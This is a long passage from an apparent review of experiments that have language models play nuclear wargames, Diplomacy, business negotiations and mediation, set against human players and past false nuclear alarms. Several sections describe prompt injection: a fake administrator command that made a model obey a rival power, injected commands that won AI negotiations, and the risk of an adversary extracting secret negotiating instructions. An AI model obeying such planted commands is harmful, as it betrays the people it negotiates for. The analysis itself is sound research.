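### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats confront a US aircraft-carrier group near Taiwan. Each team advises the US president and chooses from 21 actions over two moves. In the first move, the team recommends rules for opening fire, including whether a new AI weapon may pick targets or fire by itself. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team recommended, and the team plans a response. The options range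 from diplomacy to invasion, but none is nuclear, so the game can't show whether models and people differ over nuclear use.

Lamparth and colleagues first reported results for 107 national security experts in 21 teams, then enlarged the sample to 214 experts in 48 teams. For comparison, three OpenAI models each played 80 games. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then its decisions. All three models are now long out of date.

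| Player | Actions matched, 21 human teams | Actions matched, 48 human teams | Aggressive in move two after restraint in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 9 of 21 | 86% |
| Human teams | – | – | 65% |

An action counts as matched if chance could explain the difference between how often the model and the experts chose it. Because there were so few human teams, even large differences can count as matches. If the experts chose an action in half their games, a model's rate could differ from that of 21 teams by up to about 24 percentage points and still match. With 48 teams, the margin is about 18 points.

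The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the most actions, but in the smaller study it fired on the Chinese boats 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 and let the AI weapon fire by itself 19 points more often. An official would care far more about those two differences than about a match on domestic intelligence-gathering.

The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon choose targets more often than the experts did, and all three models more often increased weapons production after the misfire. But all three also chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The last column of the table makes the models look more warlike than they were, because 12 of the 14 actions in the second move count as aggressive, including foreign intelligence-gathering and deterring China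 to preserve the status quo.

The models' failure to reflect differences between players is a bigger problem for prediction. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" in some games and an "aggressive sociopath" in others, and found no significant difference in the team's actions. Such a model could not predict how Russian policy might change under a different president. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required them to discuss the options. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony".

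One cause may be that a single model wrote everybody's lines. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a crisis between two invented Central Asian countries in which each leader was a separate AI player that wrote free-form plans. Changing the leaders' personalities did change how often armed conflict broke out. This shows that a model can respond to personality, but not that it responds as a real pacifist or hawk would.

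Another useful test is whether a model reacts to new facts as people do. Suppose people put forces on alert in 30 per cent of games when China seems cautious and 50 per cent when it seems hostile. Model A does so in 60 and 80 per cent of games, and Model B in 40 per cent of both. Model B's figures are closer to the human ones, but an official could learn only from Model A that China's attitude matters.

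Lamparth and colleagues varied the AI weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate. In the enlarged study, only China's attitude had a detectable effect on the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. By this measure the two newer models resembled people more than GPT-3.5 did, although GPT-3.5 matched more of the human teams' actions.

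### Newer models and graduate students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with students on graduate policy and business courses. The students had played four training exercises, about Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East, and an American wildfire. Each group represented one government or organisation. In each round, it made an economic, a security and a political choice, each from three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two. The table shows how often each model picked the same option as the students.

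| Model | Round one (63 decisions) | Round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random among three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The best four models clearly beat that in round one, but no model did much better than chance in round two.

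Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but their prompt may offer a simpler explanation. The prompt requires the model to decide for every government in both rounds in a single answer. The students learned and discussed the results of round one before they chose again, but a model following this prompt had no results to respond to. Even a perfect imitation of the students would probably have done worse in round two under those conditions.

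The prompt also affects what we can conclude about escalation. The instructors had graded every option on a six-level severity scale. Both the students and the models chose more severe options in round two, with the largest rise for Mistral and the smallest for Qwen. The models had not seen what happened in round one, so they can't have been reacting to it. The second set of options may have been harsher, or the models may have expected a second round to be worse.

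The models' explanations were more alike than their choices. About a third of the explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation, and few were openly adversarial, although the simulated governments included Russia and China. Solopova and colleagues warn that models may therefore represent adversarial reasoning poorly. If a simulated Russian government is more conciliatory than the real one, an American offer will look more acceptable to Moscow than it is.

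### Which people should a model match?

Students may be the wrong comparison for a model meant to predict governments. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses records of American wargames in which senior officials took part. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), a review of Pauly's article, highlights the finding that these officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. A model that matched students exactly could therefore still be too aggressive to represent a government.

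If we treat Pauly's 26 games, 2 of which included nuclear use, as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the 95 per cent that Payne reported for language models. But the officials played different crises under different rules, and some of their opponents had no nuclear weapons, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the players.

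How much a game shows about restraint also depends on how tempting nuclear use was in it. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO's forces stayed out, the players' restraint would not be surprising. Another game, DETEX, is better evidence of restraint because its designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive as they could and the players still saw no good use for them.

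The reasons players gave are a less certain baseline. Pauly found fear of retaliation in 12 games and ethics in only 3, but Ludvik considers about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In one case, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in a limited conflict and that using them might lead to escalation, but Pauly recorded only the fear of escalation. Scores for whether a model gives the same reasons as human players would therefore be uncertain too.

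Pauly's games differed so much that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one fact. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, avoided this problem by running the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. Schneider told The Record that players in such games usually sit in groups of four to six and take roles such as head of state or finance minister. In this game, each team governed a country in two separate crises with an equally strong rival over a disputed region.

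The teams differed only in what they knew about NC3. Some had a way to hack the rival's system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. Many scholars had predicted that a country with a vulnerable system would fire early, before it lost control of its weapons. Schneider and colleagues found no such immediate pressure. Teams that could hack the rival became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces. Teams with a vulnerable system were more inclined to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

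Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with these results. A model that used nuclear weapons whenever its own system was vulnerable would be reflecting the scholarly literature rather than the players' behaviour.

Real leaders may act differently from players, though there is a little evidence that the games are realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Some players, such as Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real nuclear crises. But McNaughton's remark is only one official's impression. Pauly's records come from American games, and Lamparth and colleagues say their sample leans towards an American point of view. A model that matched such players perfectly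 might reproduce their mirror-imaging when an official asked it to play the Chinese leadership.

### Replaying 1914 and 1962

Researchers can compare language models with real past leaders, including foreign ones. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play the governments of 1914, of 1939 and of ancient China's Warring States period. They hid the countries' names and altered some details so that the models would not simply repeat their training data. Each model played each period seven times. The table gives average accuracy for 1914, as percentages, and results from a second test in which the researchers showed the models the real names and told them to follow history.

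| Model and names | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, disguised | 78 | 55 | 92 |
| Claude 2, disguised | 61 | 17 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5, disguised | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-4, real | 97 | 14 | 100 |
| Claude 2, real | 97 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, real | 97 | 13 | 100 |

The score for declarations of war is the number of declarations that appear in both the simulation and the historical list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model gets four of the five historical declarations right and adds two that never happened, it scores 4/7, or 57 per cent. The historical list wrongly omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914. GPT-4 had Britain and Germany go to war in one of its seven runs, and this correct result lowered its score.

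With real names, all three models produced nearly the same alliances, which suggests that they were reciting memorised history. They did badly on declarations of war because they listed those from the whole war instead of its first weeks. With disguised names, the results varied between models and between runs, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that the models were reasoning. The variation does show that the models were not reciting word for word, but a model can still partly recognise an island empire with the world's strongest navy, or an assassination that sets off a chain of alliances, and favour a world war as the outcome without recalling each step.

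Hua and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the First World War never happened. War still broke out in the disguised simulation, so they argue that the result does not depend on memory. However, the false history used the real names, and if the model did not connect Austria-Hungary with its disguised version, the training could not have made the simulation peaceful, whatever else the model remembered.

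Changing a simulation's starting conditions reveals more about the model than comparing its outcome with history. Cutting Germany's army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000, or tripling France's, had no clear effect on when or whether they went to war. Changing the instructions had a large effect. Countries declared war in the first round when the prompt encouraged aggressive action, and there was no war in ten rounds when it urged caution. A model that reproduces the events of 1914 but whose results do not depend on army size is a poor tool for arms control, which requires predicting how changes in forces affect behaviour.

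In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) simulated the Cuban missile crisis 60 times. The two sides alternated for at most four turns, and at each turn a model playing one side proposed up to three actions. Another model then scored every possible ending for both sides. Ordinary software worked backwards from the endings to find the path on which each side made its best choice at every turn. That path counted as de-escalation in 56 of the 60 runs (93 per cent).

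The intermediate steps matched history much less well. Jansen and Pehlke classified each step as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting. In the 43 runs with four steps, the type was right 54 per cent of the time at the first step, 44 per cent at the second, 35 per cent at the third and 100 per cent at the last. Random guessing among the four types would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the 17 shorter runs, the middle step was right only 29 per cent of the time.

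The high figure for the ending is also less impressive than it looks. None of Kroenig's 20 crises ended in nuclear use, so always predicting no nuclear use would be right for all of them. The method also favours peaceful endings. If the scoring model scores nuclear war very low for both sides, as any sensible one would, software that looks for each side's best choice will usually avoid it. The software works back from a list of possible endings, and leaders in 1962 had no reliable list of that kind.

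### A fairer test

A model may also get an ending right only because it has memorised it. Suppose a model that reasons well has a 70 per cent chance of getting the ending right, while one that has only memorised it has a 95 per cent chance. If we initially thought the two equally likely, a correct ending should lower our estimate of the probability that the model reasons well from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95)).

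The cleanest way to keep a model from recalling the outcome is to use crises whose outcome nobody knows yet, as in live forecasting tournaments, but new nuclear crises are too rare to supply many cases quickly. Researchers could instead disguise obscure past crises and ask the model to name them. They should discard any case it recognises, and apply the same check to the experts who serve as the human baseline.

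The model should then receive only the documents a government had on a given day, and assign a probability to each move the other side might make next. After scoring the forecast, the researchers would reveal the real move and go on to the next day. This keeps one early mistake from spoiling every later forecast, and it gives credit for good forecasts in the middle of a crisis, when advice is most useful. The model would have to beat both the experts and a simple rule, such as predicting that each government will repeat its last move.

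Some trials should also change an important fact. The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Researchers could remove all mention of those missiles from the papers given to the model and see whether it still predicted a deal over them. If it did, it would be reciting the history instead of responding to the papers. Because the altered crisis never happened, human teams would have to play it to provide an outcome for comparison.

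Even this test needs many cases. If a model predicts 50 per cent of moves correctly and the simple rule predicts 40 per cent, it could take about 400 decisions to tell them apart reliably. At five decisions per crisis, that means 80 crises, and probably more because decisions within a crisis are related. The ICB list of more than 470 crises is long enough if the documents exist. Kroenig's 20 nuclear crises would supply only about 100 decisions.

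### Do machine games tell us only about machines?

Panda and Reddie object in principle to replacing human players with language models. They argue that wargames are a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that treating them as a search for the best strategy is a "category error". When language models play each other, the results are data about language models. Panda and Reddie would use models for tasks that don't require them to decide as a person would: writing scenarios, suggesting an adversary's possible responses to human players, and searching hundreds of pages of notes after a game.

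The raw results from language models are data only about the models. They could be informative about people if researchers calibrated the models against human players, just as a mercury thermometer can measure a fever because somebody has checked how mercury responds to heat. If a model ordered nuclear alerts 20 percentage points more often than human teams in each of ten different crises, and ordered them in 60 per cent of games in an eleventh, a reasonable estimate for people in the eleventh would be 40 per cent. If the model's error had instead ranged from 10 points too low to 50 points too high, the rate for people could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent.

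The evidence so far suggests that the models' errors vary by scenario. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, agreement between the models and the students was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, where governments were competing. Partly for that reason, Adl and Williams chose the dispute over Greenland as a hard test in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), and had eight models play it 3,604 times. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. People might do the same, but no human teams played that game, so Panda and Reddie's objection fully applies.

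Taken strictly, their objection would also rule out human wargames as evidence about leaders, since those games yield data only about players. Most researchers accept the inference from players to leaders because both are people and may share fears, habits and training. Using a model adds another inference, from the model's choices to those of players, and errors in the two inferences can add up.

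The objection is strongest when a game is played to find out why people act as they do. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion after a game essential, because it brings out assumptions that players may never have stated before. A model can match a team's choices without sharing any of those assumptions. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the simulated advisers agreed about everything, which shows how differently a model can arrive at a similar choice.

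Researchers could use an existing game to test the calibration argument, though only for choices. They could run current models through the four conditions that Schneider and colleagues gave their 115 human teams, work out a correction to the models' choices from the less intense crisis, and use it to predict what people did in the more intense one. If the correction did not carry over from one crisis to the other in the same invented world, there would be little reason to trust it in a real crisis.

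## Experiments with machines as negotiators and mediators

In most of the wargames described so far, models chose actions from a list. A treaty negotiator has to work out which terms the other side might accept and then persuade it to agree. Researchers have tested machines at these tasks in a board game, invented business deals and political discussions among members of the public. None of those experiments involved governments negotiating a treaty.

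### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate before each turn, often in private, but the rules do not bind them to their promises. They then all submit their orders at the same time.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the full game of Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. One part planned Cicero's moves, and a small language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

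Cicero could have won through better moves rather than good negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate its playing skill from its negotiating skill in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which people took two to four of the seven seats and copies of Cicero took the rest. Before each round of talks, the people recorded the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move and then made it.

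| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1 per cent of the time. Cicero was therefore the stronger player, but by a smaller margin than its record suggests.

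Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies that sent messages about moves gained about 0.2 supply centres over copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages might matter more in games against people, though Cicero's suggestions in those games succeeded only half as often as a person's.

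The players knew that some opponents were machines, so distrust may explain part of that gap. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, against 7.1 per cent of those from other people, although Cicero appears to have broken its word less often. The software that detected broken commitments was wrong about half the time, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide. People also lied more often to Cicero, marking as lies 273 of their messages to it (about 5 per cent) and 45 of their messages to one another (about 2 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because people expected a machine not to hold grudges. A government that negotiated through a machine might get less honest answers for the same reason, even if the machine was truthful.

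### Language models in the game since Cicero

Ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each scored model played France 20 times against six copies of one small model. Larger models generally did better, although the game software rejected 6 to 14 per cent of orders as invalid. The models are now well out of date, and the test was modest because they played the easiest power against weak opponents.

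The instructions made a large difference. The small model Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and 9 of 10 with one that included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". The second prompt also gave examples of useful orders, so the aggressive tone may not explain all of the improvement.

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. A model playing Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, had one round of talks to improve its relations. Mistral-Small, another small model, played the other powers. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted relations more than twice as far. A diplomat would ignore such a command, so persuading a language model is poor evidence of skill at persuading people.

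In games of Diplomacy, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not talk, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. That reluctance is a weakness in the game, where only one player can win and every alliance eventually has to end. But a warhead limit depends on the same reluctance, and both sides can benefit from the limit for decades.

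Programs that play without messages can still help people explore possibilities. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) records what the expert player Markus Zijlstra learned from Diplodocus, another Meta program. In one game, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home territory early on, which players often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra later adopted some of its ideas. A negotiating team might benefit similarly from a proposal its own members would have dismissed, though the team would have to check that the other government wouldn't treat the proposal as an act of war.

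### Bargaining over chairs, flats and jobs

Business negotiations are closer to treaty talks in that both sides can gain from a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every negotiator ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions. The AI negotiators bargained with one another in about 120,000 negotiations. These covered the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and a tenancy and a job offer, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues.

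Negotiators instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often and left the other side more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. When negotiators reached a deal, however, warm ones got worse terms than cold ones, while dominant ones got better terms.

Whether warmth helps a negotiator therefore depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose a warm negotiator reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and scores 50 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 70 per cent of the time and scores 60. If failure is worth nothing, the warm negotiator averages 45 points and the cold one 42. If failure is worth 20 points, the cold negotiator does better, averaging 48 points to the warm one's 47. For a government that would be acceptably well off without a treaty, a model that nearly always reaches agreement may be conceding too much.

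Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations against the AI negotiators, though they were still collecting data. People's ratings of these negotiations correlated at 0.54 with the ratings AI counterparts gave. Practising against a model can therefore give a rough idea of how a person would react, but the AI ratings leave most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

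Some negotiators succeeded through prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message so that the model reading it obeys them. The fake administrator's command in Diplomacy worked the same way. A foreign ministry that used a model to read the other side's messages would have to assume that the other side would try this.

### The Habermas Machine

A mediator's job is to find words that every side can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this for groups of citizens. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. Small groups in Britain discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

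Each member first wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Software combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and picked the winners. The members ranked the winners themselves and wrote criticisms of the best one, which the machine used to produce new drafts. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

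Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when members only read one another's opinions. Another trial with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later discussion of the project, the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The machine at first weighted minority opinions in proportion to their size, then gave them more weight than that after the criticisms.

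However, an election is the wrong way to choose a treaty text. Suppose three of five governments prefer text A to text B, while the other two prefer B and would refuse to sign A. The election picks A by three votes to two, but only B can become a treaty among all five. The designers could change the rule. An earlier version of the system used one based only on the least satisfied member. That is closer to an NPT review conference, where any government can block agreement.

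Unlike diplomats, the participants also spoke for themselves, could change their minds within 15 minutes, and did not have to act on the statements they endorsed. A diplomat persuaded by a draft would still need approval from their government, which would have to take warheads off its missiles if it agreed. The experiment supports using a machine to write a first draft from conflicting positions, but it can't show that governments would sign the result.

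### Tools for diplomats

Several research institutes have built tools for real conflicts, but most have published demonstrations without tests. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025), researchers gave language models 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks on Ukraine. They asked the models about past agreements, then about obstacles in Ukraine, and finally for three draft deals of increasing ambition.

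The most ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which neither Ukraine nor its Western partners would want. When the researchers asked for a version more favourable to Ukraine, the model proposed that Ukraine stay non-aligned but be free to join NATO. The drafts were also weak on verification, which is central to arms control. CSIS showed that a model can produce alternatives quickly, and checked that the model's general themes matched academic research. It did not evaluate whether the drafts helped negotiators or whether either side would have accepted them.

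CSIS also built a simulator for a Ukraine settlement, which its *Strategic Headwinds* explains. A user assembles a deal from 20 items, such as security arrangements and economic terms. The simulator estimates how satisfied Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would be, how willing each would be to compromise, and whether any is likely to walk out. AI helped to identify the 20 items, but the scores came from a survey of experts. It is therefore a convenient way to combine expert opinions, but its predictions of Russian behaviour are no better than those experts' understanding of Russia.

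A May 2025 NPR story, carried by Michigan Public as *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, gives a different impression. It describes a model, trained on peace treaties and news articles, that finds areas of agreement. It also covers work, partly funded by the Pentagon, on monitoring ceasefires and preventing nuclear war. The only systematic evaluation it reports tested how often eight models recommended force and involved no negotiating. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS laboratory, told NPR that when the researchers asked a model about deterrence in the Arctic, it speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. That mistake is obvious, but a tired delegate could easily miss a clause that made Ukraine both non-aligned and free to join NATO.

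In October 2026 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, presented a tool that simulates individual leaders. HCSS's *ARENA* (2026) builds each simulated leader from a psychological profile based on ratings by political psychologists. In its first study, seven such leaders responded to the collapse of a ceasefire in Ukraine. HCSS combined four causes of the collapse with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and ran each of the 16 combinations ten times.

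Those 160 runs show that the tool can produce a range of crises. HCSS calls the results hypotheses and says ARENA is not a forecasting tool. That caution is justified, partly because ten runs per combination are few. If the simulated leaders escalated in three of ten runs, the model's true escalation rate for that combination could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not show whether the simulated Putin resembles the real one. Expert profiles may work better than the simple labels, such as pacifist, that made no difference in Lamparth and colleagues' game. HCSS could test this by swapping two leaders' profiles and checking whether their behaviour changed as political psychologists would predict.

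### A warhead limit as an example

An invented negotiation between the United States and Russia shows where such tools could help. The two countries disagree about a cap on deployed strategic warheads, about inspections and about whether to declare short-range weapons. The table gives the points each side earns by getting its way on each issue. A halfway compromise on an issue earns each side half its points. Either government will walk out if a deal is worth less than 60 points to it.

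| Issue | United States wants | US points | Russia wants | Russian points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead cap | 1,900 | 20 | 1,550 | 50 |
| Inspections | Frequent visits to bases | 50 | No visits | 10 |
| Short-range weapons | Declare all | 30 | Declare none | 40 |

A language model could first compare the draft with earlier treaties. New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. If the new draft left out that rule, a country with 50 bombers carrying ten warheads each would have 500 warheads counted instead of 50, which would make the same cap much tighter. A model can look for such changes across hundreds of pages and several languages. Large negotiations need this kind of help. Gabriela Ramos, who worked on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, described having to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries, according to Digital Watch's *How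 AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

If the two sides split every difference, each gets 50 points, which is too few for either to accept. If they trade instead, so that Russia gets its cap, the United States gets its inspections, and Russia declares half of its short-range weapons, the deal is worth 50 + 15 = 65 points to the United States and 50 + 20 = 70 to Russia. Ordinary software can find this deal once it has each side's points. A language model could help by suggesting issues to add and by writing the conditions that a simple choice between cooperating and refusing leaves out.

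*Rehearsing objections.* The American team could have a model play the Russian delegation and object to the draft. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University, describes a wargame about the Arctic in which an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The system acted coherently and put real pressure on the human players, but it tended to behave too rationally and to neglect leaders' psychology and the regime's interests. A rehearsal like this would probably prepare the Americans well for an objection to the number of inspections, but less well for a president who rejects foreign inspectors because their visits would make him look weak.

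The model lacks much of the information that decides the outcome. Suppose Russia's secret instructions value avoiding inspections at 40 points and avoiding declarations at only 10, the reverse of what its diplomats have implied. The deal above would then be worth 55 points to Russia, which would reject it. Each side could still get about 63 points from a deal in which Russia gets its cap, declares all its short-range weapons and accepts two-thirds of the inspections. A model that had only the public positions would recommend the wrong trade, and Russia, like the governments in Fearon's argument, would have a reason to hide its real priorities.

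Washington could give a model its secret negotiating instructions and keep them on a closed system if it used the model only for rehearsal. A model that exchanged messages with the Russians would be riskier, because they could try to extract the instructions by prompt injection. Ordinary software can at least stop a model from making forbidden offers. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament that included nine language models, in which each model received exact numerical limits and separate software enforced the bargaining rules. Such software could enforce a cap of 1,550 warheads, but not an instruction to avoid looking eager.

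The table also treats each country as a single person. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of them can block a deal that the president values at 65 points. A model could estimate the senators' votes from their speeches, but the president might win some of them over with promises on unrelated subjects. In Russia, the people who could obstruct a deal may never have stated their views in public.

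An AI model can't commit a government to an agreement. Andrew Moore, of the Center for a New American Security, told NPR that AI systems might eventually start a negotiation and leave people to settle the final details. But if an American system offered a cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the Russians would want to know whether the president would stand by it. The offer would tell them little unless he would, and in that case the United States would already have made a concession.

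### Trust between leaders

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study how leaders come to trust each other, argue that AI can complement human judgement in a nuclear crisis but can't replace it. Their brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) centres on "security dilemma sensibility", a leader's openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognition that their own actions may have caused that fear. Holmes and Wheeler think AI could encourage this attitude by finding patterns that analysts miss, while leaders build trust by meeting in person. They also warn that relying too heavily on AI could make diplomacy impersonal. They support the argument with theory and thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, so it still needs testing.

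In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler use the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as their main example of trust. They point out that the two men met at four summits between 1985 and 1988, each building on the last. The two leaders signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, which could explain both the friendly meetings and the treaty. Obama and Putin also met several times, but their relationship remained hostile.

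The experiments give the argument mixed support. People lied to Cicero more than to one another and were more suspicious of it, which fits the idea that a machine can't take a leader's place. But just instructing AI negotiators to be warm left their counterparts more satisfied, so wording can produce some of the goodwill that diplomats attribute to personal relationships. Being satisfied after selling a chair is very different from believing that a rival will honour a warhead limit next year, and none of these experiments measured that kind of trust.

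A model could easily have produced a warning for American analysts in 1984 that Soviet leaders might be afraid, but telling fear from ambition is harder. Like a low VRYAN score, a report of fear means little if the model would produce it almost as often for an ambitious government. Suppose analysts start with a 15 per cent chance that the other side is afraid, and a model reports fear in 90 per cent of cases where it is real and 20 per cent where it isn't. Its report should raise their estimate to 44 per cent. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy researcher, pointed out the opposite danger to NPR, citing the Munich agreement of 1938, which looked like de-escalation at the time but gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia and did not prevent the war. To test Holmes and Wheeler's claim, researchers could give analysts disguised historical cases of frightened and ambitious governments, let half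 of the analysts use a model, and count how often each group mistook one kind for the other.

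## Accidents and experiments that show how people treat automated advice

A model can improve a decision only if the people it advises believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

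### American false warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack used for testing entered the live warning system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Warning screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. It looked like a real all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as Wright explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015).

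A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that officers had dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to Brown, no nuclear forces went on alert. But ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts.

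A faulty component, probably a 46-cent chip, caused the next serious alarm, at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the component began replacing some of the zeros with twos. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, then 200. Six minutes after the first false display, it also showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The alarm lasted about half an hour, and the fault recurred three days later.

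*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, found that officers disbelieved the false warnings on their screens because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war.

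Some forces reacted despite the officers' doubts. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

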